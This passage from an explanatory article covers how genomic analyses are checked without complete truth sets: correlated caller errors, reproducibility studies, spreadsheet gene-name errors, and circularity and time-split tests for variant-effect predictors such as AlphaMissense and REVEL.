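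Lesack and Wasmuth (2024), in *The impact of FASTQ and alignment read order on structural variant calling*, repeated the shuffling test with long reads from worms and plants. In the worms at 20-fold coverage, about 2% of the calls from the program pbsv differed between the original and shuffled files. At full depth, around 146-fold, 71% differed, compared with about 3% for each of two other programs. These figures count any difference in a variant's entry, but at 20-fold coverage, fewer than half of pbsv's differences affected the variant's type, position or filter status. One cause was a sorting step that kept reads with the same starting point in their input order.

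A failed test can also mean that the tester's expectation was wrong. All three programs that Giannoulatou's team tested failed when the team flipped each read to the opposite DNA strand. The programs are designed for paired reads that face in a particular direction, so the team concluded that the failures did not reveal a fault in the programs.

AI models need the strand test too. The two strands of DNA carry the same information in complementary letters, so for many tasks a model should give the same answer for either strand. Ma (2025), in *Reverse-Complement Consistency for DNA Language Models*, found that three models changed 2% to 16% of their classifications when given the other strand, even after training intended to prevent this. As a control, Ma tested the models on identifying which strand a gene was on, a task where the answer should change. Forcing the models to be consistent made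 them worse at that task.

Passing a metamorphic test is weak evidence of accuracy, because a variant caller that reports no variants for anyone would pass every shuffling test. A model can also pass without learning the property being tested. *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026) found that Evo 2, a large DNA model, appeared stable under strand reversal because of the mix of short letter patterns in each sequence, not because it had learned that the strands are equivalent.

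### Agreement and correlated errors

Sequencing the sample again with a different technology catches errors peculiar to one machine. Porubsky and colleagues used HiFi reads to find 613 apparent new mutations in short tandem repeats, then tried to confirm them with short reads from Element Biosciences. The short reads were conclusive in only 80 cases. They confirmed 3 of 20 mutations in runs of a single letter, where HiFi reads are weak, and 53 of 60 in other repeats. A long-read check also rejected 42 of the 605 new single-letter mutations that an older Illumina study had reported in the same family.

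A second sequencing technology can't help much where both technologies perform poorly. Hansen and colleagues tested four technologies and found that all performed poorly on DNA rich in G and C. Laboratories also tend to align both sets of reads to the same reference genome, so an error in the reference affects both.

Agreement between two callers is misleading when they make the same errors. If each site has only two possible answers, each caller is wrong at 1% of sites, and their errors are independent, then both are wrong at 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of sites and exactly one is wrong at 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98%. Comparing the callers exposes only the sites where one is wrong, because with two possible answers, callers that are both wrong always agree.

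| Errors the callers share | Sites where they disagree | Sites where both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 19,800 (1.98%) | 100 (0.01%) |
| Half of each caller's errors | 10,000 (1.0%) | 5,000 (0.5%) |
| All | 0 | 10,000 (1.0%) |

From the first row to the second, disagreement falls by nearly half, but hidden errors increase fiftyfold and neither caller becomes more accurate. A laboratory that chose a pair of callers because they agreed more often would choose the worse pair.

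Scores for genome assemblies can be similarly misleading. Developers often score an assembly with k-mers, which are strings of a fixed number of letters, here 31. A program lists every 31-letter string in a set of reads, then looks for strings in the assembly that aren't on the list. Each of these probably contains an error. Hansen and colleagues checked such scores by comparing assemblies directly with the complete HG002 genome. For three assemblies built from PacBio reads, the k-mer scores were too high by 7.9, 7.9 and 11.7 units. The list of strings came partly from PacBio reads, so a mistake typical of PacBio data could appear in both the assembly and the list and go undetected. The method also doesn't penalise an assembly for missing sequence.

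Every 10 units on this scale is a tenfold change, so scores that were 7.9 and 11.7 units too high mean the real error rates were 6.2 times (10^0.79) and 14.8 times (10^1.17) as high as the scores indicated. An assembly with a k-mer score of 50 should have one error in 100,000 letters, but it would have about one in 16,000 if the score were 7.9 units too high, and about one in 6,800 if it were 11.7 units too high. Two assemblies that included nanopore reads had scores 0.4 and 1.4 units too low, probably because they contained correct sequence that the PacBio and Element reads had missed.

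The same k-mer method produced the estimate of 750 errors in the complete HG002 genome, so that number is probably too low as well. The genome includes nanopore data, which may make the bias smaller, but nobody has a more accurate HG002 genome with which to measure the bias.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Statisticians have devised ways to calculate how accurate several methods are when nobody knows any of the answers. Two callers aren't enough, because one agreement rate can't determine two error rates. With three, the calculation works under a strong assumption. Let *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ be the error rates, and let *a*₁₂ be the share of sites where callers 1 and 2 agree minus the share where they disagree. If there are two possible answers and the errors are independent, then

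*a*₁₂ = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂)

and likewise for the other pairs. Combining the three equations gives

(1 − 2*e*₁)² = *a*₁₂ × *a*₁₃ / *a*₂₃

For three independent callers that are each wrong at 1% of sites, every *a* is 0.9802 − 0.0198 = 0.9604. The square root is 0.98, which gives the correct *e*₁ of 1%.

Published methods allow for classifiers that make different numbers of false positives and false negatives. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) describes one that alternates between estimating the true labels and using them to estimate each classifier's error rates. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, proved that their estimates approach the true accuracies as the data grow, provided the errors are independent. The Hui-Walter method from epidemiology, which *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled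 Data* (2024) adapts to continuous streams of data, needs only two tests if there are two populations with different disease rates. Each population supplies three independent proportions, and the resulting six are enough to solve for the six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the disease rate in each population.

All of these assume conditional independence, which means that for a given true answer, one method's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If the three callers above share half of their errors, each pair disagrees at 1.0% of sites and every *a* is 0.98. The formula then gives an error rate of 0.5%, half the real rate. If they share all their errors, it gives zero. More data won't help, because the formula has no term for shared mistakes. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) states more generally that the correlation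 between errors is a separate unknown that cannot be calculated from the error rates.

Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, added outside information as logical rules, such as a rule that two labels can't both be true. On four data sets, their estimates came within a few per cent of the true accuracy. That precision would be useful for a mediocre classifier but is too coarse for variant callers whose error rates are below 1%.

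According to *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013), methods can make nearly independent errors when they have different designs or use separate sources of information. Variant callers seldom meet that condition because they usually work from the same reads, aligned by the same program to the same reference genome, and many were trained on the genomes of the same seven people.

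## Does a reproducible analysis give a correct result?

Researchers can also repeat an analysis without a truth set, but they often mistake a repeatable result for a correct one. "Reproducible" has two meanings, and neither guarantees that the output is correct. Computational reproducibility means that the same code, run on the same data, gives the same output. *Genomic reproducibility in the bioinformatics era* (Baykal, Łabaj and colleagues, 2024) uses "genomic reproducibility" to mean that the software gets consistent results from new reads when a laboratory sequences the same DNA again with the same protocol. A pipeline that uses the unmasked GRCh38 will miss most variants in the gene CBS on every rerun and in every laboratory, because that reference genome contains a false copy of the gene.

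### Rerunning published code

Many biologists publish their analyses as Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine code, notes and results. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) collected the notebooks associated with 3,467 papers and tried to automatically rerun those written in Python.

| Stage | Notebooks left |
|---|---|
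| Found | 27,271 |
| Written in Python | 22,578 |
| Came with a standard list of the software packages they need | 15,817 |
| All listed packages could be installed | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the original results | 879 |

Of the 10,388 notebooks whose listed packages could be installed, only 8.5% gave the original results. Notebooks usually failed because the code could not find or load a package it needed, which suggests that the authors' lists were incomplete. Another 1,249 notebooks stopped because a data file was missing or the code looked for it in a folder on the author's computer.

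Other surveys also found low reproducibility rates. *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* cites a survey of public notebooks on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which 24% ran and 4% gave the same results. It also cites an attempt to replicate 255 machine-learning papers, which succeeded for 63.5%. The 2026 review *Cancer genomic data systems in precision oncology* gives published rates of roughly 0% to 26% for cancer genomics workflows.

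These failures are weak evidence that the papers were wrong. A person could probably repair many of the notebooks by installing one more package, which an automated test doesn't attempt. The 324 notebooks that ran but gave different results are more worrying, though some of the differences may be trivial.

### Why the same analysis gives different output

A genomics pipeline chains many programs, and each relies on libraries that other people maintain. *FairFlow*, a 2026 paper on reproducible software, explains that a team can fix the version of its main program while the libraries it relies on keep changing. Each new installation may then differ slightly from the last.

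Small differences matter most when a cut-off turns a number into a yes or no. *Omics data discovery agents* (2026) describes AI agents that reanalysed five published data sets of protein and RNA measurements. The agents' values correlated with the published ones at 0.85 to 0.997. But the lists of proteins or genes that differed significantly between groups had a Jaccard index (the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one) of only 0.44 to 0.51. If the lists were equally long, roughly a third or more of each was missing from the other. Most of the mismatches were close to a cut-off, and nothing that was significant in both analyses changed direction. The agents often could not obtain the exact software version that the original team had used.

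Reference genomes, gene catalogues and databases such as ClinVar also have new releases, so the same code may run on different data a year later. *Software engineering for reproducible pipeline development in bioinformatics* (2026) recommends identifying input data by release date or by checksum, a short string of characters computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does.

Many programs also use random numbers, generated from a starting value called a seed. The same seed gives the same numbers only if the generator stays the same. *A multi-omics digital research object for the genetics of sleep regulation* reports that a student new to the project repeated parts of its analysis with a newer version of one program. The random numbers apparently changed despite the fixed seed, and the number of significant genes in one group went from 870 to 872, but the conclusions did not change.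 In neural networks, the seed usually sets the initial parameters and the order of the training examples, so a different seed produces a different model.

Parallel execution, which splits a job among several processors, can change results even without random numbers. The aligner BWA-MEM uses each group of reads it processes to estimate the typical length of the DNA fragments. Baykal and colleagues describe a test in which splitting shuffled reads into separate portions changed this estimate and therefore the alignment. The order in which a computer adds numbers can also change the result, because it rounds along the way. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and gets 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Processors that run neural networks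 may add numbers in a different order each time, which can push a borderline score over a threshold.

Manual steps are the hardest to repeat because they may leave no record. Users can run a notebook's code blocks in any order, and the order can affect the result. If someone corrects a value by hand in a spreadsheet, nothing in the code shows it.

Containers and workflow managers remove some of this variation. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs. *Advantages of Software Containerization in Public Health Infectious Disease Genomic Surveillance* (2025) advises laboratories to refer to a container by its digest. A digest identifies one exact version, whereas maintainers can move an ordinary version label to a new container. A workflow manager runs the steps in order from a written description, so nobody has to type commands by hand. *Fifteen Years of the Genome Analysis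 Toolkit as the De Facto Standard* explains that descriptions for the variant caller GATK are written in a language called WDL, and that a program called Cromwell can run them on a single machine, a cluster or a cloud service. Containers and workflow managers don't make the analysis more accurate, and a container with a faulty program in it will keep giving the same faulty result.

### The same DNA in several laboratories

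The US Food and Drug Administration led the largest tests of genomic reproducibility, in a project called Sequencing Quality Control 2 (SEQC2). *The Sequencing Quality Control 2 study* (Mercer, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 300 scientists from 150 organisations took part between 2016 and 2021.

*Assessing reproducibility of inherited variants detected with short-read whole genome sequencing* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2022) compared variant calls from the DNA of eight people, which six laboratories sequenced in triplicate. The team called variants with 56 combinations of aligner and caller. The caller had the most effect on agreement between the triplicates, accounting for more than 60% of the influence in a statistical model. The aligner came second, the sequencing equipment and laboratory mattered less, and the choice of person hardly mattered. The team ran the programs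 mostly on default settings and left out GATK's usual filtering step, so a well-tuned pipeline might vary less. They did not test DeepVariant.

Three laboratories that sequenced the same four people agreed on about 95% of single-letter variants but only 75% to 78% of indels. Sequencing beyond 30-fold coverage improved agreement only slightly for single-letter variants, but helped more for indels.

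Pan and colleagues also measured how often reproducible calls were correct by comparing the variants that the short-read methods found consistently in HG001 with a draft Genome in a Bottle truth set. Among these calls, 0.007% of single-letter variants and 4.3% of indels were false. In the most reproducible parts of the genome, nearly all of the indel errors were wrong genotypes, meaning the methods agreed on the right variant but the wrong number of copies. The consistent calls also missed about 9% of the truth set's single-letter variants and 30% of its indels, mostly in repeats and other regions where short reads align poorly.

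Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Whole genome and exome sequencing reference datasets*, did a similar test for cancer. Six centres sequenced a breast cancer cell line and healthy cells from the same donor 12 times, both as whole genomes and as exomes. To measure agreement, the team used this score:

O = Σ (*i*/*n*) × *O*ᵢ / Σ *O*ᵢ

Here *n* is the number of call sets and *O*ᵢ is the number of mutations that appear in exactly *i* of them. The score is the average share of call sets in which a mutation appears. If 800 mutations appear in all three of three call sets, 100 in two and 100 in only one, the score is (800 + 67 + 33) / 1,000 = 0.90. A program that made the same 1,000 false calls in every run would score 1, the maximum.

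Exomes scored lower than whole genomes and varied more between centres, partly because DNA was damaged during preparation. Exome libraries had shorter DNA fragments, and the longer a laboratory sheared the DNA, the more damage there was. Damaged G's can pair with A instead of C, and after copying they look like mutations from G to T. Illumina machines read each fragment from both ends, which helps to expose the damage, because a real mutation should be about equally common in both sets of reads, while the damage produces an excess in one. Repeating the preparation and sequencing removed many random artefacts and improved accuracy more than running a second pipeline on the same reads. Running the second pipeline also increased the number of missed mutations.

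Laboratories tend to agree more on genes they know well. In *A comparative assessment of clinical whole exome and transcriptome profiling*, two centres processed the same tumours and agreed on 88% to 93% of all mutations and on every call in 154 cancer-associated genes. In *Cross-oncopanel study reveals high sensitivity and accuracy*, SEQC2 tested eight commercial cancer gene panels. False calls were more common outside the high-confidence coding regions, which lowered reproducibility there.

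Even a correct result may fail to reproduce if the sample is small. SEQC2 tested five assays for tumour DNA in blood at twelve laboratories, and all five became unreliable for mutations with a frequency below 0.5%. Mercer and colleagues attribute this limit to the small amount of DNA in the samples. If a tube contains 1,000 copies of a gene and 0.1% of the patient's copies have a mutation, the tube will contain one mutant copy on average. More than a third of such tubes will contain none, and sequencing those tubes more deeply won't detect the mutation.

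### A family with identical twins

China's Quartet Project supplies reference DNA from a father, a mother and their identical twin daughters. The twins should have almost the same variants, and those variants must be consistent with inheritance from the parents. In *Quartet DNA reference materials and datasets for comprehensively evaluating germline variant calling performance*, Ren, Duan and colleagues (2023) sequenced each person's DNA 27 times, in nine batches at six laboratories, and analysed all the reads with the same GATK pipeline.

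The repeats gave a consistent genotype for all four people at 5,708,723 positions. At 7,329 of these, the genotypes broke the rules of inheritance. The team inspected 4,761 of the 7,329 and confirmed 3,221 as real, mostly new mutations or variants inside large deletions, where the usual rules don't apply. It could not confirm the other 1,540, even though their genotypes were consistent across the repeats.

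The team removed far more calls after comparing the remaining ones with PacBio reads and a genotyping array. They dropped 61,532 single-letter variants and 61,152 indels that had passed the tests for reproducibility and inheritance. Some of these may be real, because most of the calls that PacBio reads did not confirm were in repetitive regions, where either technology could be wrong.

One pipeline for structural variants shows that consistent results can be misleading. It reported about 98% of its variants as present on both chromosome copies in all four people. These genotypes always fit the inheritance rules, so the pipeline's deletions did well on the family check despite a low F1 score against the truth set.

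Ren and colleagues also found batch effects. The data differed most between family members, as they should, but they also differed between sequencing platforms. The team trained a machine-learning filter for each batch, using the quality measurements of variants that fit the family's inheritance. The filters raised precision and agreement between batches, but they also discarded some true variants. A laboratory that judged the filters by agreement alone wouldn't notice that loss.

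### Gene names that turn into dates

Some spreadsheet errors are perfectly reproducible. If someone opens a list of genes in Excel, it may convert the gene names SEPT2 and MARCH1 to the dates September 2 and March 1. It can also convert an identifier with an E between digits to a number in scientific notation. Anyone who repeats the step will get the same dates, and code that reads the damaged file will give the same output every time. The original name may be impossible to recover, because the genes MARC1 and MARCH1 both become "Mar-01".

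*Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* surveyed 35,175 Excel files that 18 journals published alongside papers from 2005 to 2015. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) had at least one gene name error. The rate was above 20% in *Nature* and *Nature Genetics*, perhaps because papers in prominent journals come with more and larger files.

The committees that name genes changed the human and mouse names. SEPT2, for example, became SEPTIN2. But *Gene name errors*, a 2021 follow-up, imported the gene names of other species from the Ensembl database into Excel and found 1,544 that still turned into dates, in 104 groups of organisms. Researchers also kept publishing human and mouse gene lists with these errors. *Gene Updater*, which presents a repair tool, examined files that several journals published in June 2022 and found date errors in 28 (35%) of the 81 that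 contained gene names. The earlier 19.6% counts papers rather than files, so the two rates can't be compared directly. The tool repaired 22 of the 28 files. The other six had ambiguous March dates and no other information to identify the gene.

Rerunning an analysis will not expose the error if the rerun starts from a spreadsheet in which software has already converted gene names to dates. Someone has to check the file from before the conversion or notice that a gene has a date for a name.

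### What reproducibility makes possible

A reproducible analysis lets other people find where an error came from. When Gihawi, Ge and colleagues added the human genome to their *Streptococcus* database and changed nothing else, the drop in the count could only have come from that addition. If the program had given a different count on every run, the test would have been much harder to interpret. Samuel and Mietchen mention an epidemiology paper with a public notebook. Others used the notebook to repeat the analysis, which eventually led to the paper's retraction.

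Repeating an analysis from the start can also show how far an error spread. *Retraction of ‘known sequence features can explain half of all human gene ends’* (2023) retracts a machine-learning study of the signals that mark where a gene's RNA copy ends. The authors discovered an error in a file on their website that listed false end sites one model had picked out. Later steps used this file as input, so rerunning only those steps would presumably have confirmed the published result. The authors instead repeated every analysis to rebuild the file. Most of the findings held, but a dramatic improvement in telling real sites from false ones disappeared.

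Sequencing reference DNA in every batch helps separate faults in the process from biological differences. Suppose one hospital reports twice as many indels per patient as another. If both also sequence the Quartet DNA and the gap appears there too, the patients can't be the cause. Ren and colleagues estimate that four reference samples in a batch of 96 raise the cost by about 5%. For measured quantities such as gene activity, *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies using a reference-material-based ratio method* divides each sample's value by that of a reference sample from the same batch. If an instrument reads 20% too high for both, the ratio is still right. Corrections that don't use a shared reference are riskier because they may remove a real difference between two groups of patients as if it were a difference between laboratories.

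## How are disease-variant predictors tested when the labels come later?

A laboratory can add reference DNA to every batch, but no reference sample shows whether a rare variant causes disease. The hardest cases are missense variants, which change a single amino acid in a protein and whose effects range from none to severe disease. *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* (Tejura, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of missense variants in about 4,000 disease-associated genes are still of uncertain significance. Variant effect predictors already score nearly all of them.

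### From an amino acid change to a score

ESM-1b is a protein language model. Its developers hid some of the amino acids in millions of protein sequences and trained the network to guess them. For each position in a protein, it therefore gives a probability for each of the 20 amino acids. The score of a variant compares two of these probabilities:

score = ln [P(new amino acid) / P(original amino acid)]

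If the network gives the original leucine a probability of 0.6 and proline 0.0006, the score for replacing leucine with proline is ln(0.0006/0.6), or −6.9. A strongly negative score means the change would be unusual in such a protein. The network learned nothing about disease, so users have to assume unusual changes tend to be harmful.

AlphaMissense, from Google DeepMind, adapts the AlphaFold network and so uses protein structure as well as sequence. Its developers fine-tuned it on population data instead of diagnoses. They used variants common in humans or other primates as harmless examples and unobserved variants as proxies for harmful ones.

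REVEL is a meta-predictor built on the scores of 13 other predictors, according to *Updated ACMG/AMP specifications for variant interpretation and gene curations*. *Beyond the Black Box* explains that REVEL's developers used disease labels, training it to separate rare variants in the general population from mutations in the Human Gene Mutation Database (HGMD), a licensed collection of disease variants from the scientific literature.

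### How a laboratory reaches a label

Most laboratories that submit labels to ClinVar follow guidelines that two American professional bodies published in 2015. They list types of evidence, such as how common a variant is, whether relatives with the disease also carry it, experimental results, and predictor scores. A newer version uses points. Supporting evidence of harm counts for 1 point, moderate for 2, strong for 4 and very strong for 8, while evidence that a variant is harmless subtracts points. A total of 0 to 5 means uncertain significance, 6 to 9 likely pathogenic, and 10 or more pathogenic.

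Suppose a child with severe epilepsy has a variant that neither parent carries (strong evidence, 4 points) and that is absent from population databases (1 point). With 5 points, the variant is classified as uncertain. If it also has a high REVEL score, which counts as supporting evidence and adds 1 point, the total is 6 and the label becomes likely pathogenic.

ClinVar rates its labels with stars. One star usually means a single laboratory submitted the label and stated its criteria, and two stars mean several laboratories agree.

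### How long labels take and how often they change

The largest study of waiting times comes from the testing company Invitae. *Rates and Classification of Variants of Uncertain Significance* (Chen, Facio and colleagues, 2023) analysed tests of 1,689,845 people between 2014 and 2022, 41% of whom had at least one uncertain variant. Of 512,983 different variants that were uncertain at some point, the company reclassified 7.3%, four-fifths of them as benign or likely benign. Reclassification took an average of 30.7 months for variants that became benign or likely benign, and 22.4 months for those that became pathogenic or likely pathogenic. These averages cover only the reclassified variants, so they are a poor guide to how long the other 93% will take.

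Reclassification rates in ClinVar are even lower. *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?* found that laboratories had changed only 0.79% of the 571,850 classifications they submitted between January 2016 and July 2019 by the end of that period. As the earlier study of four laboratories showed, such figures mostly reflect how rarely anyone reassesses a variant. Hahn (2024), in *Variant classification changes over time in the clinical molecular diagnostic laboratory setting*, reports that cancer clinics in Ontario reassessed 23.7% of their variants and reclassified 7.2%, or about 30% of those reassessed.

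Studies of single diseases give very different results:

- Pleasant, Boggan and colleagues (2025), in *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance by race, ethnicity, and ancestry*, followed uncertain variants in 13 breast cancer genes at two centres in Michigan.
- Fernandez-Falgueras, Coll and colleagues (2024), in *The importance of variant reinterpretation in inherited cardiovascular diseases*, reviewed all 1,425 variants, other than benign ones, that a Spanish heart unit had reported over ten years.
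- Kowanda, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Improvement of variant reclassification in genetic neurodevelopmental conditions*, used a registry of people with conditions such as autism and intellectual disability, which had evaluated 2,834 test reports.

| Study | Uncertain variants | Time | Reclassified towards benign | Reclassified towards pathogenic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (Pleasant and colleagues) | 1,032 in 932 people | Mean of 2.8 years to a change | 18% | under 2% |
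| Inherited heart disease (Fernandez-Falgueras and colleagues) | 1,136, from a cohort of 618 patients | One review in 2022 of reports from 2012 to 2021 | 26% | 3% |
| Neurodevelopmental conditions (Kowanda and colleagues) | 351 | Median of 3 years to an upgrade | 4% | 25% |

Much of the difference comes from the kind of evidence available. Testing the parents of a child with a neurodevelopmental condition can show that the child's variant is new. That makes it more likely to be the cause, because new mutations are rare and this one is in a gene that fits the symptoms. Confirming that a mutation was new was the main reason for 29 of the 89 upgrades. The registry also removes participants whose variant proves benign, so its 4% may be too low.

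In the heart study, labels usually changed because a variant turned out to be too common to cause a rare disease. This was the reason for all 342 variants that the team moved to benign or likely benign. The team downgraded two-thirds of the 226 variants first reported as likely pathogenic, including 46 that became benign or likely benign. Every variant that moved from pathogenic or likely pathogenic to benign or likely benign had received its original label before the 2015 guidelines, so the changes partly reflect stricter rules.

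The studies also counted label changes differently. The Spanish team reviewed every variant in its study, whereas Pleasant and colleagues counted only changes that testing companies had reported to the clinics. More of the breast cancer variants may therefore qualify for a new label than have received one.

### Circularity by variant and by gene

Developers can test a predictor on existing labels instead of waiting for new ones, but circularity can then inflate the score. *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays* distinguishes two kinds. In variant-level circularity, the test includes variants that the developers used for training. In gene-level circularity, the test variants are new but come from the same genes as the training variants.

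Overlap between training and test variants is easy to remove if developers publish their training data. For a meta-predictor, that includes the data used to train its components. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* describes a benchmark that excluded a tool's score for any variant that the tool or one of its components had trained on. The team left out 14 tools because their training data were unavailable.

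Gene-level circularity is harder to notice. For example, a model could memorise only the share of known variants in each gene that are pathogenic, and give that share as the score for every new variant in that gene.

| | Gene A | Gene B |
|---|---|---|
| Known variants | 90 pathogenic, 10 benign | 10 pathogenic, 90 benign |
| Score for every new variant | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| New variants in the test | 18 pathogenic, 2 benign | 2 pathogenic, 18 benign |

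Researchers usually measure predictors by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen pathogenic variant scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counted as half. A test with 20 variants of each kind has 400 pairs. If the pathogenic variant scores higher in 324 pairs, the two tie in 72, and the benign one scores higher in 4, the AUC is (324 + 36) / 400 = 0.90.

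AUC = (324 + 72/2) / 400 = 0.90

Within either gene, all the scores are the same, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than chance, even though the predictor looks good overall. The score can't help a doctor distinguish a patient's new variant in gene A from any other variant in that gene.

*Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* checks whether a model has memorised proteins by comparing its results on two test sets. In the first, every protein has both pathogenic and benign variants. In the second, each protein has only one kind, so a model that has memorised proteins will do much better there. Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026), in *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions*, found a similar problem in tests that combine parts of the genome where the share of pathogenic variants differs.

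A time-split test prevents variant-level circularity because it uses only labels that appeared after training. In *AnnotateMissense*, Muneeb and Ascher (2026) show how much the choice of test can matter. They trained a model on 132,714 ClinVar variants, using 303 inputs that included older predictors' scores. They measured its performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. The model scored 0.94 when they repeatedly held out a random fifth of the variants, but 0.76 on 298,353 variants with newer labels.

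Circularity probably explains much of the drop. The random split put variants of the same gene in both training and test sets, and some of the older predictors may have been trained on the test variants. Without the older predictors and population frequencies, the score on the random split was also 0.76. But the removed inputs contain real information, and the newer variants may have been harder to classify, so the drop can't be attributed to circularity alone.

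### The CAGI 6 test

The most thorough published time-split test is part of the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI), a recurring challenge for programs that interpret variants. In its sixth round, teams had until October 11, 2021 to submit scores for every missense variant that a single-letter change can cause. Rastogi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, then waited until spring 2023 for labels to appear in ClinVar and HGMD.

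They removed any variant labeled before the deadline and any other variant affecting the same amino acid, because such variants nearly always share a label in ClinVar. They also removed variants with a frequency above 5%, which count as benign under the guidelines. This left 6,103 pathogenic and 4,353 benign variants in 2,115 genes.

Six teams submitted 12 of the 60 predictors in the comparison. The other 48 were published tools, none trained on disease labels from after the deadline. The test was less strict for some predictors. For example, AlphaMissense came out in September 2023, when all the test labels were already available, though Rastogi and colleagues excluded the variants that its developers had used to decide when to stop training.

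| Predictor | Uses population frequency as an input | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ClinPred | Yes | 0.92 |
| MetaRNN | Yes | 0.92 |
| BayesDel, version with frequency | Yes | 0.91 |
| VARITY_R | No | 0.88 |
| AlphaMissense | No | 0.88 |
| REVEL | No | 0.87 |
| ESM-1b | No | 0.85 |
| phyloP (how little a position has changed in evolution) | No | 0.76 |
| Each gene's earlier share of pathogenic labels | No | 0.74 |

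The last row is the memorising model from the example above, which nearly matched phyloP without using any information about the variant itself. To remove this advantage, Rastogi and colleagues made a smaller test set of 2,140 variants, with equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants in each gene. Many meta-predictors did worse on it, but AlphaMissense, ESM-1b and other models not trained on disease labels did not. The smaller set may be too strict, since some proteins tolerate changes less well than others.

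An AUC of 0.88 means that AlphaMissense puts about one in eight pairs of pathogenic and benign variants in the wrong order. The figure averages over every possible cut-off, while a laboratory uses only one or two. When Rastogi and colleagues looked only at cut-offs that flagged at most 5% of benign variants, REVEL did slightly better than AlphaMissense. AlphaMissense did better at cut-offs that caught at least 95% of pathogenic variants. A laboratory reporting results to patients needs few false alarms, whereas a researcher looking for the cause of an undiagnosed disease needs to avoid discarding the right variant, so the two may need different tools.

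Skipping difficult variants can also improve a predictor's measured performance. EVE, a model trained on the evolution of protein families, gave no score for 37% of the test variants. Only 4,769 variants had scores from all 26 main predictors, and 23 of the 26 performed better on these than on the full set.

### Why frequency helps and when it misleads

Natural selection tends to keep harmful variants rare, so a variant carried by one person in 200 is unlikely to cause a severe childhood disease. ClinPred and MetaRNN therefore benefit from taking a variant's frequency as an input, which AlphaMissense doesn't do.

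Frequency helps much less when every candidate is rare. A patient with a rare disease has many rare but harmless variants, and rarity can't separate them from the one causing the disease. Rastogi and colleagues tested this by comparing the pathogenic variants with benign variants of different frequencies. ClinPred, MetaRNN and BayesDel all did much worse on the rarest benign variants. The effect was clearest in BayesDel, where the version that uses frequency had an AUC about 4 points higher overall but did worse on the rarest group than the version without it. ClinPred and MetaRNN still beat most other tools on that group, so they don't depend on frequency alone.

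The advantage in the full test may also be partly circular. Laboratories use frequency to decide that a variant is benign, as the Spanish heart unit did for all 342 of its benign and likely benign reclassifications. A predictor that takes frequency as an input can therefore match the laboratory's label without using any information about the protein. Removing variants with frequencies above 5% doesn't prevent this, because for a rare disease the guidelines also treat much lower frequencies as evidence that a variant is benign. A laboratory that adds such a predictor's score to its own frequency evidence counts the same fact twice.

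### Which variants get a label first

A time-split test covers only the variants that had labels by the time of the test, and these aren't a random sample. Chen and colleagues found that evidence of a new mutation was more than 1,000 times as common among variants they upgraded as among those that stayed uncertain. Variants in well-studied genes, or with an obvious effect, are also likely to get labels sooner.

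A predictor can look more accurate than it is when easy variants get labels before hard ones. Suppose it is right for 95% of easy variants and 70% of hard ones, and there are equally many of each. Its true accuracy is 82.5%, but if nine-tenths of the early labels belong to easy variants, its measured accuracy would be 92.5%. Waiting longer would help only if the hard variants eventually got labels.

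Precision also depends on the share of tested variants that are pathogenic, though AUC does not. In the CAGI 6 test, 58% of variants were pathogenic, compared with about 20% of those that Invitae resolved. A predictor that correctly classifies 90% of pathogenic variants and 90% of benign ones would have a precision of 93% in the CAGI 6 mix and 69% in Invitae's.

A model trained on labelled variants may therefore misclassify the uncertain ones. *A machine learning framework for predictive interpretation of variants of uncertain significance* describes a model trained on ClinVar labels and applied to 40,894 uncertain variants in hereditary cancer genes. It classified 47% of them as pathogenic or likely pathogenic and 22% as benign or likely benign. The developers attribute the high pathogenic share to the patients, who had cancer testing and are therefore more likely to carry damaging variants.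 But the patients in the breast cancer study also had cancer testing, and 92% of their reclassified variants moved towards benign. The variants that remain uncertain may differ from those already resolved, but a model that classifies twice as many variants as pathogenic as it does benign is probably producing many false positives.

The labels are also not always right. *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time* searched the 1000 Genomes Project, whose participants had described themselves as healthy, for genotypes that should cause a serious metabolic disease. Eleven ClinVar variants produced such a genotype, and ten of them had lost their pathogenic label by December 2020.

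In the CAGI 6 test, only 788 of the pathogenic variants had a ClinVar label. Most of the pathogenic labels came from HGMD, which doesn't apply standard rules to the evidence. Every predictor did better on the variants with ClinVar labels. That could be because HGMD has errors or because ClinVar tends to contain easier cases. Rastogi and colleagues also tried using only labels with at least two ClinVar stars, which left 20 pathogenic and 27 benign variants. Nearly all the predictors improved, and some had a perfect AUC. With so few variants, though, a single pathogenic variant that scores below all the benign ones lowers the AUC by 0.05, which is more than the gap between ESM-1b and AlphaMissense.

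### When predictors serve as evidence for the label

In the earlier example of the child with epilepsy, the REVEL score supplied the sixth point. If a tester later uses the resulting label to assess REVEL, the test partly compares REVEL with itself.

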